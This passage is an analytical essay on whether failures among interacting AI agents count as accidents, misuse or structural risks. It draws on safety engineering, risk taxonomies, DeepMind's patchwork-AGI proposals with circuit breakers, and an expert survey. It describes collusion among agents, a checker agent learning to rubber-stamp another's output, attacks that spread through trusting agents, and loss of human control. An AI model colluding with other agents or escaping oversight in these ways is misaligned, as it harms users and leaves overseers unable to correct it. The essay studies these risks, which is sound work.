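This view depends on what counts as a system. Amodei and colleagues' looser description of an accident mentions only a system that somebody deployed for a task, so it can cover a group of agents. But the governments and railways in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the First World War were also connected. If connection alone made them a system, the war would count as an accident, and the structural category would lose its main example and have little left in it. The argument therefore needs a narrower definition of a system, such as a set of parts that somebody puts together or runs for a purpose.

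If a system must have a common purpose, only some groups of agents qualify. Ten agents that one company deploys to do its work clearly form a system. Agents that belong to rival companies and happen to draw on the same pool of resources have no common purpose, although the platform they use may have one.

"Did not intend" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the harm went against what somebody intended the group to do, as when a company's agents exhaust a supply that the company wanted to preserve. Or it may mean only that nobody had any intention for the group. On the second reading, traffic jams, price bubbles and many historical events would count as accidents.

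### Perrow's normal accidents

The best support for the view that the system as a whole fails comes from research on industrial disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked why plants with trained operators and many safety devices still have catastrophes. One of his main cases was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was small, but together they misled the operators about what was happening in the reactor.

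Perrow attributed such events to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators can't see or quickly understand. If a machine on an assembly line stops, the next machine runs out of work, and anyone watching can tell why. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, the same pipe or pump may serve several functions, so trouble in one subsystem can disturb another that seems unrelated, and operators have to infer what is happening from instruments.

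The other property is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the one before, in a fixed order and with little slack. People can't pause the process or improvise a substitute while they work out what has gone wrong.

A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A university is complex, and a decision in one department can have odd effects in another, but there is usually time to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled but has fewer hidden interactions. When a system has both properties, small failures combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the system's design, not because they were frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, since each one adds parts that can interact.

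AI agents could easily have both properties. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper on large networks of agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to interact too often for human overseers to keep up. One remedy they propose, automatic circuit breakers, would in effect loosen the coupling. The breakers would react to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or a group monopolising a resource. They might raise the cost of transactions for particular agents, limit how often those agents can use a service, or pause all non-essential activity until someone has analysed the problem.

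If a breaker of this kind had frozen the ten hoarding agents' withdrawals when the total first jumped, their owner would have had time to find the rule that caused the hoarding.

Perrow's theory doesn't fit every multi-agent failure, because the accidents it describes begin when parts fail, even if the failures are trivial. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck, but neither car in the driving experiment had a comparable fault.

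### Leveson's failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, studies accidents in which no part fails. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a good example. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, and sensors in the legs briefly signalled contact with the ground. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Legs of that kind normally produced such signals, and the software did what its specification required, but the specification did not include a requirement to ignore signals that came too early.

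Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. People decide what must never happen, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and controllers, which can be people or machines, enforce that limit. Controllers may fail because nobody set the limit, they act wrongly or too late, their picture of the situation is out of date, or two of them give conflicting instructions. Managers and regulators are controllers too, since they set limits for the people and machines below them.

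The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how conflicting instructions can do harm. The aircraft's automatic warning devices told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller and the second obeyed its device, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either source of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, much as either country's road rule would have cleared the way for the emergency vehicle.

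Leveson's approach handles some cases better than the counterfactual test does. Under that test, the empty pool was a structural failure when each agent took 12 units a day but not when each took 11. Leveson's approach treats the two cases the same way, because in both, total withdrawals had to stay within 100 units a day and nobody enforced that limit. It also covers cases with two parties, which fit the structural view badly.

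This doesn't show that multi-agent failures are accidents rather than structural risks. Leveson's controllers include company managers and regulators, and she pays close attention to how cost and competition wear down safety margins. She counts roughly any unplanned loss as an accident. The Uber crash would qualify, and the pressures on the engineers would be part of the explanation. Someone who calls a failure an accident in this sense could agree with someone who calls it structural about every cause and remedy.

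Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident" more narrowly, for cases in which a particular AI system misbehaved. Safety engineering supports the claim that a group of agents can misbehave as a whole, but it gives no reason to stop the investigation there and leave out the incentives of the people who connected the agents.

### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* is the clearest example of a taxonomy that classifies multi-agent failures as accidents. Its compilers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them in two ways. One classification groups the risks by kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks are subdomain 7.6, in the domain "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The other subdomains there cover AI systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness,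 lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems.

The description of 7.6 is less one-sided than its place in the taxonomy. It attributes multi-agent risks to incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and to the structure of multi-agent systems, which can create cascading failures and new security weaknesses. A supporter of the structural view could accept this description as written. The taxonomy puts races between AI developers under "competitive dynamics", in the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm, and so separates interactions between AI systems from interactions between the organisations that build them.

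The position of 7.6 may also partly reflect how the compilers built the list. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas, coded the risks in their database against it, and revised it when risks didn't fit. They added the domain for safety and failures, which took in several kinds of risk that the original six areas didn't cover. The position of 7.6 is therefore only weak evidence that anyone had concluded that failures among interacting agents are accidents.

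The second classification concerns causes, and it is more informative. It has three parts:

- *Entity* records whether a source attributes the risk to a human decision, to an AI system's decision, or to something else, including interaction between humans and AI.
- *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after people deploy the system.

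All three record how the original documents present a risk. The compilers did not investigate causes themselves.

The table compares multi-agent risks with three other subdomains in *The AI risk repository*. The figures are shares of each subdomain's entries, and the remaining entries are unclear or mixed.

| Subdomain | Attributed to AI | Attributed to humans | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
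| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 66% | 6% | 28% | 43% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 66% | 18% | 5% | 72% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 74% | 8% | 52% | 14% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 10% | 65% | 40% | 45% |

Multi-agent risks fall between ordinary technical failure (7.3) and misalignment (7.1). In 23% of the multi-agent entries, the source attributes the risk to the intentional action of an AI system, and in only 2% to the intentional action of people. Most of the "intentional" entries are therefore not misuse, because the label also covers an AI system pursuing an outcome it expects. Many of the entries about intentional AI action may still describe accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, which includes misalignment. The timing of the harm also fits this reading, since 83% of the entries concern harm after deployment and 2% harm before it.

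However, these percentages are based on few entries. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the risks in the database and come from only five of the 74 documents, including the study by Hammond and colleagues. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the project has yet tested whether other coders would classify the risks the same way.

A more basic problem is that the entity code has no separate value for an interaction between several AI systems. Its only options are a human, "an AI system" and "other". A coder who reads about two agents that clash, though each works as intended, must either attribute the clash to AI or choose "other", which accounts for 28% of the multi-agent entries. So the 66% figure doesn't mean that sources usually blame a faulty AI system. The compilers acknowledge a related simplification, and cite Leveson for the point that many risks arise from the interaction of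 human decisions and AI behaviour.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate heading for interacting agents in its contents list. Its chapter on malfunctions is divided into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control", and its chapter on systemic risks is divided into parts on the labour market and human autonomy. The chapter on malicious use covers criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

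The first full edition of the report, in 2025, had a longer list of systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition based on system safety, lists them as labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. Of these, "single points of failure" is the closest to a multi-agent failure, because many agents may depend on one model or service and fail together. No heading in the 2026 contents list mentions single points of failure.

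The two cars would probably fall under malfunctions in the 2026 scheme, since the failure was not malicious and didn't affect society at large. But neither heading in that chapter suits the failure. Each car was reliable in the sense that it did what its trainers had taught it, and "loss of control" usually refers to AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing, and that general objection applies here. The scheme is compatible with the accident view, but its headings don't commit anyone to that view.

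### The group as one misaligned agent

A bolder version of the accident view holds that the group is itself an agent, with abilities and perhaps goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues call this possibility emergent agency and list it among their seven risk factors. In one of their examples, separate AI tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design dangerous compounds, although none could do so alone.

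Tomašev and colleagues develop the idea much further. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. Most safety research assumes it will first appear as a single system from a single developer. Their small-scale example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce although no member could do so alone. One agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results.

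A patchwork could suddenly become more capable if someone introduced better software for assigning tasks. It could also become more capable gradually, without any central organiser, as agents found each other through shared directories and bought each other's services. People could be part of the patchwork too, if agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow tasks or physical work.

Cost is an important part of the case for this scenario. Top models are expensive to use for simple work, so companies have reason to connect cheaper specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues also argued that individual agents still lacked important abilities, noting that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. That part of the argument quickly became dated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier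 AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A more capable single model makes a patchwork of agents less necessary, though the patchwork may still be cheaper.

The scenario was explicitly about future networks, and the financial report illustrates only an ability that belongs to a group. Misalignment also requires something like a goal. Here Tomašev and colleagues draw on philosophical work about group agents such as corporations, which may have beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members. They distinguish group agents from markets, where prices can combine information that no single trader has, but each trader pursues its own ends and the market itself need not have a goal.

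One way to test for a group goal is to ask whether the agents would look for another route to an outcome if someone blocked their usual one. Suppose the owner of the hoarding agents refills the pool. The agents see that it is no longer shrinking and stop increasing their withdrawals, whereas a group trying to empty the pool would look for a way to take more. Calling the hoarders a single misaligned agent is therefore misleading, even though their behavior is orderly and harmful. The label would better fit pricing agents that found a new way to coordinate each time a regulator closed off the old one.

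A weaker claim doesn't assume that the group is itself an agent. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use the term "agentic alignment drift" for cases in which agents that seem aligned in isolation settle into collusion or other coordinated schemes through communication and repeated interaction. Each agent pursues its assigned goal, but the result departs from what the designers intended. They cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided up commodities or reduced competition without being told to collude. Audits of individual agents can miss this, so they want researchers to treat alignment as a property of the whole system, including the agents' roles, incentives and supervision.

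This supports the accident view insofar as it locates the unintended behaviour in the group. But they explain that behaviour by incentives, and their remedy is to change the rewards and penalties that the agents face. A group can be "misaligned" in their sense for the same reasons that lead other writers to call the failure structural.

Whether or not the group counts as an agent, someone has to define its boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues say that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival and that people might not recognise it at once. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information over a long period. They also note that owners can delete, restart or copy agents, and that agents can create other agents. The system's members may therefore differ before and after an accident.

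### Groups that nobody designed

The accident view faces its most serious difficulty when agents belonging to many principals meet in an open environment. Each principal has intentions for its own agent, but there may be nobody with intentions for the group. In that case, there is no design for the group's behaviour to depart from.

In a discussion under Krueger's 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed using "accident" for any bad outcome in which an AGI does things that its designers never wanted it to do. He then described a case in which the generals of two countries each direct an AGI to win a war, accepting that it will kill people on the other side and innocent bystanders. Each AGI does what its side wants, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes concluded that this was neither an accident nor misuse by his definitions, though he considered such cases marginal.

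Krueger thought it would be odd to say that the designers had intended that outcome, and suggested that intentions are best understood as incomplete specifications. Byrnes had offered a broader definition, which covered anything that the people who started "the AGI code" did not specifically want. Krueger objected that this assumes there is one such piece of code, which greatly narrows the range of possible risks. The assumption is false for a network of agents from many companies.

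One answer is to call an outcome unintended if every principal would have rejected it. That seems fair, and it works for many conflicts, such as the empty pool, because all the owners end up worse off, but it works badly for collusion. Two shops whose algorithms learn to keep prices high may not have planned the result, but they profit from it and may be glad to let it continue. Their customers would object, but the customers didn't make the algorithms and don't use them.

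Whether a multi-agent failure counts as an accident of the group may depend on whether someone has set rules for how the parts should interact, rather than on how many owners the parts have. The aircraft that collided over Überlingen belonged to companies in different countries, and no single designer had built them both. But they flew in airspace with a clear purpose and common rules for keeping aircraft apart, so investigators could say what should have happened and where the arrangements had failed.

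The proposals by Tomašev and colleagues would give groups of agents something similar. They recommend markets in which every agent has a permanent identity tied to its legal owner and a registered role that determines what it may do. Records would let investigators trace a harm back through a chain of interactions, and one could compare the agents' collective behaviour with the market's purpose and rules. Tomašev and colleagues say developers who deliberately build a modular AGI could in principle include safeguards from the start, but they worry more about a patchwork AGI that emerges without anyone planning it.

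The accident view is therefore most convincing when the agents have one owner or are bound by one effective set of rules. It is least convincing, and the structural view strongest, when the agents have many owners and nobody can make them all follow the same rules. Two groups of agents that behave identically could belong in different categories because only one operates on a platform with rules.

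### Accidents that people could foresee

Krueger's main complaint about the word "accident" is that it excuses companies that deploy AI recklessly, and this applies even when it is clear whose intentions count. He expects companies to be reckless unless regulation stops them, as he thinks happens by default with any technology that can do a lot of damage to outsiders. He argues that they should have known better, that some of them almost certainly did, and that good intentions are no excuse. He thinks "misuse" is no better, because it implies a villain who wanted the disaster, whereas in his view most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later added that he mainly objected to treating every harm as either an accident or misuse.

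Other commenters supported Rohin Shah's reply that people still blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's official inquiry had "accident at Three Mile Island" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that people in road safety are moving away from the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was responsible.

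Perrow's theory is more useful here than examples of how people use the word "accident", because it distinguishes predicting a particular accident from knowing that one will eventually happen. Engineers may be unable to predict which small failures will combine, or when, but they can know that a complex and tightly coupled system will sooner or later produce such a combination. For Perrow, this increased the responsibility of those who chose to build the system, and he thought society should abandon nuclear power altogether.

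The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A company that releases thousands of agents into a shared market may not be able to predict a particular chain of errors. But Hammond and colleagues described miscoordination, conflict and collusion in detail in 2025, so the company would struggle to claim later that it didn't know they could happen. One could reasonably call the failure an accident and still call the company negligent.

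Shah was speaking of risks from deploying a technology or product, and he agreed with Krueger that in other situations "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. That limit matters more for multi-agent failures than it did in the original exchange. A company that deploys a fleet of agents is in much the same position as Boeing, but when agents from a hundred companies interact, nobody has deployed the group as a whole. Calling the group's failure an accident could then make it harder to see what each company did wrong.

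Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and accepted that there might be a rhetorical case against the structural label. He still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think AI developers only need to be more careful, when the developers' incentives push them to be less careful. Greater care could prevent many failures if a single owner ran all the agents, but in an open market a careful company would still have to deal with everyone else's agents.

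## The view that they cut across all three categories or need their own

Suppose ten agents empty a shared pool because each takes more whenever it detects that the level has fallen. If one company owns all the agents and wrote that rule without foreseeing the result, the failure looks like an accident. If ten companies own them and any company that held back would lose business, it looks structural. If a saboteur sends the agents false readings to trigger the hoarding, it is misuse. The agents affect each other in the same way in all three cases.

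People who think that multi-agent failures cut across the three categories argue that "accident", "misuse" and "structural" describe why a harm happened, while "multi-agent" describes how many AI systems took part and whether their interaction mattered. Crash statistics make a similar distinction. The police can record both that a driver was drunk and that two vehicles collided, without having to choose one as the correct category.

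People who want a separate category for multi-agent failures can accept all of this. They think interaction causes enough distinctive problems to deserve its own heading, even if some failures then appear under two headings. Traffic lights, for example, are meant to stop vehicles from hitting each other, whatever the drivers' reasons, and they do little to stop a single driver from hitting a tree.

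However, the two questions are separate only if "multi-agent" refers to AI agents. Governments and companies can create a structural risk that involves only one AI system, but if they counted as agents too, nearly all structural risks would be multi-agent.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues built their taxonomy around interaction rather than cause. Besides miscoordination, conflict and collusion, they describe seven risk factors, which they consider largely independent of the agents' precise incentives:

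- *Information asymmetries* arise when some agents know things that others don't. Two agents may fail to agree on a price that would suit both, because neither can tell what the other would really accept. Agents can also use private information to deceive each other.
- *Network effects* are large changes in a group's behaviour that follow from small changes in its members or in the connections between them. An error can spread from one agent to many, or agents that are too alike can all fail at once.
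- *Selection pressures* come from the ways in which people train agents and choose which ones to use. Competition may favour aggressive agents, and agents may also pick up bad habits from human data.
- *Destabilising dynamics* occur when agents keep adapting to each other. The result may be a feedback loop, an endless cycle or a sudden change in the behaviour of the whole group.
- *Commitment and trust* become a problem when agents can't convince each other that they will keep a promise, so that they miss deals from which both would gain. The ability to make binding commitments has its own dangers, since it makes threats credible and can lock an agent into a mistake.
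- *Emergent agency* is the appearance of abilities or goals in a group that none of its members has.
- *Multi-agent security* covers attacks that use many agents, as well as weaknesses that agents acquire by being connected, such as a breach in one that spreads to others.

Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete or that the factors are mutually exclusive. The factors also apply to people and companies, who bluff, break promises and overreact to each other. But AI systems differ from both, so the risks take different forms and call for different solutions. For example, a developer can easily copy an AI system and spread its training cost over millions of instances, so a fault in the model may turn up in all of them.

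Hammond and colleagues note that some multi-agent risks come from general incompetence or vulnerability more than from the agents' objectives. The risk factors therefore usefully supplement the three failure modes, which depend on those objectives and on what people intended the agents to do.

### Failure modes and factors crossed with causes

If interaction and cause are separate questions, each failure mode and each factor should be compatible with all three causes. The table gives an example of each combination, all hypothetical except the two cars from the driving experiment.

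| | Accident | Misuse | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two cars trained on different road rules block an emergency vehicle. | A saboteur changes the road rule in half of a company's cars. | Carmakers keep incompatible signalling systems because switching is expensive, and their cars can't agree on who goes first. |
| Conflict | Two divisions of one firm forget to tell their buying agents about each other, and the agents bid up the price of the same part. | A firm orders its agent to disrupt a rival's deliveries, and the rival's agent retaliates until both firms lose money. | Everybody's assistant reserves several tables, and the whole town is fully booked. |
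| Collusion | A developer rewards a checking agent for agreement, and it learns to approve whatever another agent writes. | Sellers choose a pricing algorithm because it will keep prices high. | Twenty shops' pricing agents match every price cut at once, so no shop gains by making one. |
| Information asymmetries | A hospital's booking agent can't see the repair agent's calendar and sends patients to a broken scanner. | A forger convinces two firms' agents that each has broken their agreement. | Agents fail to settle a dispute because each side gains by overstating its case. |
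| Network effects | One agent misreports a figure, and the agents that rely on it spoil a company's whole forecast. | A propagandist plants a false story with a few well-connected news agents. | Every firm saves money by connecting its agents to the same hub, so any outage there stops them all. |
| Selection pressures | A developer trains agents to bargain with each other and doesn't notice that the training rewards bluffing. | A swindler keeps only the sales agents that best deceive buyers' agents. | Customers prefer agents that bargain ruthlessly, and developers of fairer ones lose business. |
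| Destabilising dynamics | A company's agents hoard supplies because of a badly chosen rule. | A trader provokes other firms' trading agents in order to profit from the price swing. | Rival firms' agents all sell when prices fall, so a small fall becomes a crash. |
| Commitment and trust | A firm binds its agent to a price limit with a typing error in it, and a deal that both sides wanted falls through. | An extortionist builds an agent that can't back down, so that other agents will believe its threats. | Two firms' agents would both gain by sharing data, but neither can prove that it will keep its side of the bargain. |
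| Emergent agency | A company links several research tools and finds that together they propose dangerous compounds. | Someone combines several safe models for a harmful purpose. | Agents from many firms buy each other's services until the network has abilities that no firm planned and none can switch off. |
| Multi-agent security | A firm connects its calendar agent to its payroll agent by mistake, and salaries appear in meeting invitations. | An attacker deceives one agent in order to reach others that trust it. | Firms let their agents accept requests from strangers because those that insist on checks lose customers. |

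Knowing that a failure was a feedback loop, for example, isn't enough to classify it as an accident, misuse or structural. This supports the cross-cutting view, but only in principle, because it is easy to invent a case for each combination of failure type and category. Real failures may be concentrated in a few of those combinations. Few of the multi-agent entries in the MIT repository list intentional human action as the cause, although this could also mean that writers have paid too little attention to misuse.

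The table also doesn't separate interaction from cause perfectly. Collusion means that agents cooperate where people didn't want them to, so its definition already involves somebody's intentions. Several cases could also move to another column if we knew more about them. For example, sellers who choose a pricing algorithm because it keeps prices high are in the misuse column, but perhaps their competitors had already adopted it and they were under pressure to do the same.

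### Failures with several causes

Clarke and Whittlestone expected this kind of overlap in their clarifications about structural risk. In one of their examples, publication requirements or the hope of a better reputation encourage researchers to publish details of a language model, and other people use the model to produce misinformation on a large scale. Producing the misinformation is misuse, but the incentive to publish is a structural cause.

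They also list five risks in which AI is only a background cause. Two involve malice. Cheap misinformation can make it harder to organise a response to a global crisis, and faster progress in fields such as biotechnology may give dangerous tools to people who would misuse them. The other three require neither malice nor incompetence. AI may help states find each other's nuclear launch sites, make surveillance more rewarding, or help large companies grow into monopolies. None of the five depends on AI systems interacting with each other, which supports the claim that being structural and being multi-agent are different properties.

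Clarke later wrote that failures often mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives. One could still call a failure misuse if it came mostly from malice, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" meant.

The difficulty grows with the number of principals. Suppose ten companies' agents draw on a pool that renews by 100 units a day, so a fair share is 10 units each. One company wants to starve its competitors and takes 40 units. Two misread the supply figures and take 15 each. The other seven know the pool is shrinking but take 12 each because they would lose customers if they took less. Together they take 154 units, 54 more than the pool renews in a day.

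Seven of the ten companies responded to incentives, so by that count the failure was mostly structural. But the malicious company accounts for 30 of the 54 excess units, so by volume it was mostly misuse. The counterfactual test supports the structural label, since the other nine would still take 114 units if the malicious company stopped altogether. All three answers correctly describe the same pool, and reporting the figures for each cause seems more informative than choosing one label.

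A commenter on the clarifications suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law. It has five steps:

1. *Intent*: someone wanted the harm.
2. *Oblique intent*: they knew that it would follow as a side effect.
3. *Recklessness*: they knew that it might follow.
4. *Negligence*: they should have known that it might.
5. *Accident*: nobody could have expected them to know.

The scale works well for the company behind a restaurant-booking assistant. The company may have wanted to shut out users of other assistants, known that multiple reservations would fill the town's restaurants, known that they might, failed to consider that risk when it should have, or had no way to foresee it. The assistants behave the same way in all five cases. The scale captures differences in responsibility that the word "multi-agent" leaves out and that the choice between accident and misuse captures only crudely.

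The scale has no step for incentives, however. A company that makes multiple reservations only because all its competitors do may have known exactly what would happen, and the scale then records oblique intent but not the competitive pressure. It also measures one party's state of mind at a time, so a failure with ten principals may need ten judgements, which may all be different.

### Reasons for a separate category

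The main argument for a separate category is that work on the safety of individual systems won't necessarily deal with multi-agent risks. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons for this. Agents that serve their principals faithfully may still conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Errors that would be acceptable in one agent may compound in a network. And a group might acquire dangerous abilities or goals that nobody can attribute to any one member.

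Some of these reasons support a new category better than others. Conflict between faithful agents shows that aligning each agent is not enough, but the structural category already covers many such cases.

Compounding errors are a specifically multi-agent problem only if dividing the work makes errors more likely or harder to catch, for example because no agent sees enough of the task to notice that a figure is absurd. Suppose that 50 agents work in a chain, each introduces an error 1% of the time, and no later agent corrects it. The final result will be free of errors only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). But a single agent that performed all 50 steps with the same error rate would do no better.

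The third reason is the most distinctive, because testing agents individually can't reveal an ability that only the group has. It is less clear how often such abilities will matter.

Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety sorts risks by the countermeasures that work against them, and by that standard there is also a fair case for giving multi-agent failures their own category. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on shared conventions, secure interaction protocols, ways to detect collusion, tests against a variety of other agents, and simulations of whole networks. Most of these would make no sense for an agent that never interacted with another. However, they also recommend keeping humans in the loop and making AI truthful, which are familiar remedies for single systems.

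A separate heading could also draw attention to a neglected problem. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was neglected because groups of advanced agents were still rare or worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and because researchers were busy with the unsolved problems of single agents. Developers therefore tested their systems in isolation, even though the systems would soon meet others. A growing number of AI safety proposals also relied on several AI systems working together or checking each other, so neglecting how systems interact could undermine those safety measures too.

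Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which offers guidance for companies, makes the stronger claim that such systems "fundamentally transform the risk landscape rather than simply adding to it". If that is right, a company can't assess each agent separately and then add "interaction" to its list of risks, because interaction may change the risks it has already assessed. The guidance concerns governed systems, which best fit the accident view because someone is in a position to set the rules. A person could therefore accept the claim and still call the resulting failures accidents.

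Researchers have also begun to treat the subject as a field of its own. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored areas of AI reliability and security research by multiplying their importance by their tractability. Research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly, although six of the ten most promising approaches concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The survey report describes the high ranking of multi-agent research as a sign of growing concern that interacting systems are a "new vector of risk".

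The scores measure how promising the research is rather than how large the danger is, so a topic can rank highly partly because experts think they can make progress on it. "Vector" is also ambiguous. It usually means a route by which harm arrives, which fits the cross-cutting view at least as well as the view that multi-agent failures are a separate kind of harm.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tested the separate category by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, which include multi-agent risks, they asked how severe the risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The panel included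 staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's results page.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about. Multi-agent risks were the ninth most common area of expertise, claimed by 109 people.

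The definition the experts worked from resembles the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. It mentions conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust, but not miscoordination or emergent agency. An expert who followed the wording strictly might not have considered two cars that obey different road rules, or a group with abilities that its members lack.

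To measure severity, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. "Substantial" harm meant, for instance, up to 99 casualties or a loss of between $1 million and $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The group told experts to use the highest applicable level if a risk could cause several types of harm.

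The researchers calculated an average severity for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. In the worked example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Weighting each level by its share of the points gives an average of 2.55. The same average could come from a risk that is almost always moderate or from one that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, so the researchers also reported the probability of catastrophe.

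Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Saeri and colleagues charted every risk's score but discussed mainly the highest ones in their text. Multi-agent risks scored at most 3.44 under business as usual, because they were not among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which had that score. Mitigations lowered every risk's score by at least 0.36 points, so multi-agent risks scored at most 3.08 in the more hopeful scenario.

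Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate stayed above 5% for all 24 risks but above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the experts gave them roughly a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and organisations made a reasonable effort to prevent it.

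That is a very high number for a risk outside the top five, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, especially about the topics they work on. The definition of catastrophe also put very different harms on one scale. The results are better evidence of how experts rank multi-agent risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

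Each of the 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the panel. Multi-agent risks were again outside the top five, so at most 21.6% picked them.

Responsibility was rated from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most risks, while users and members of the public received moderate ratings at most. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, received comparatively low ratings overall.

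Experts disagreed about the role of infrastructure providers in multi-agent risks. One considered the providers highly responsible, because much of the traffic between agents passes through services they run, and they could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues use this dispute as an example of one that more data can't settle. People's positions depend on how much weight they give to immediate and remote causes, and on where they think liability should fall along the supply chain.

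The study's definition of responsibility may have added to the disagreement. It combined an obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal contribution to the harm, and the experts gave one rating for all three. A cloud company may be able to stop a feedback loop between its customers' agents without having helped to start it. Two experts could agree on both points and still rate the company differently.

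### A catalyst or a risk in its own right

The experts' written comments are more useful than the ratings for deciding between the two views. One expert argued that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On this account, better transparency would deal with agents that invent private languages, and proper controls on each deployed system would deal with those that coordinate cyberattacks.

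These remedies would help with some failures but not others. Even if every restaurant-booking assistant published all its reservations, the town's restaurants would still be fully booked. Inspecting either car in the driving experiment would reveal its road rule, but somebody would have to compare the two cars to see the danger. A limit on each booking assistant would solve the booking problem, though somebody would have to work out the right limit by considering all the assistants together.

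Other experts described multi-agent risks as a route to loss of control. One suspected that they could be a key way that people lose their agency and autonomy, which is a separate risk in the study. Society might come to depend on millions of interacting agents whose collective behaviour nobody foresaw, and be unable to switch them off while it investigated the problem. The expert compared this to releasing an invasive species. Another worried less about one very capable system suddenly emerging than about many systems dividing up work and coordinating faster than people can supervise them.

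Interaction seems more important in these comments than the word "catalyst" implies, but it is still a route to a harm that the taxonomy lists separately. An expert who rated both multi-agent risks and loss of human autonomy might have imagined the same disaster for both.

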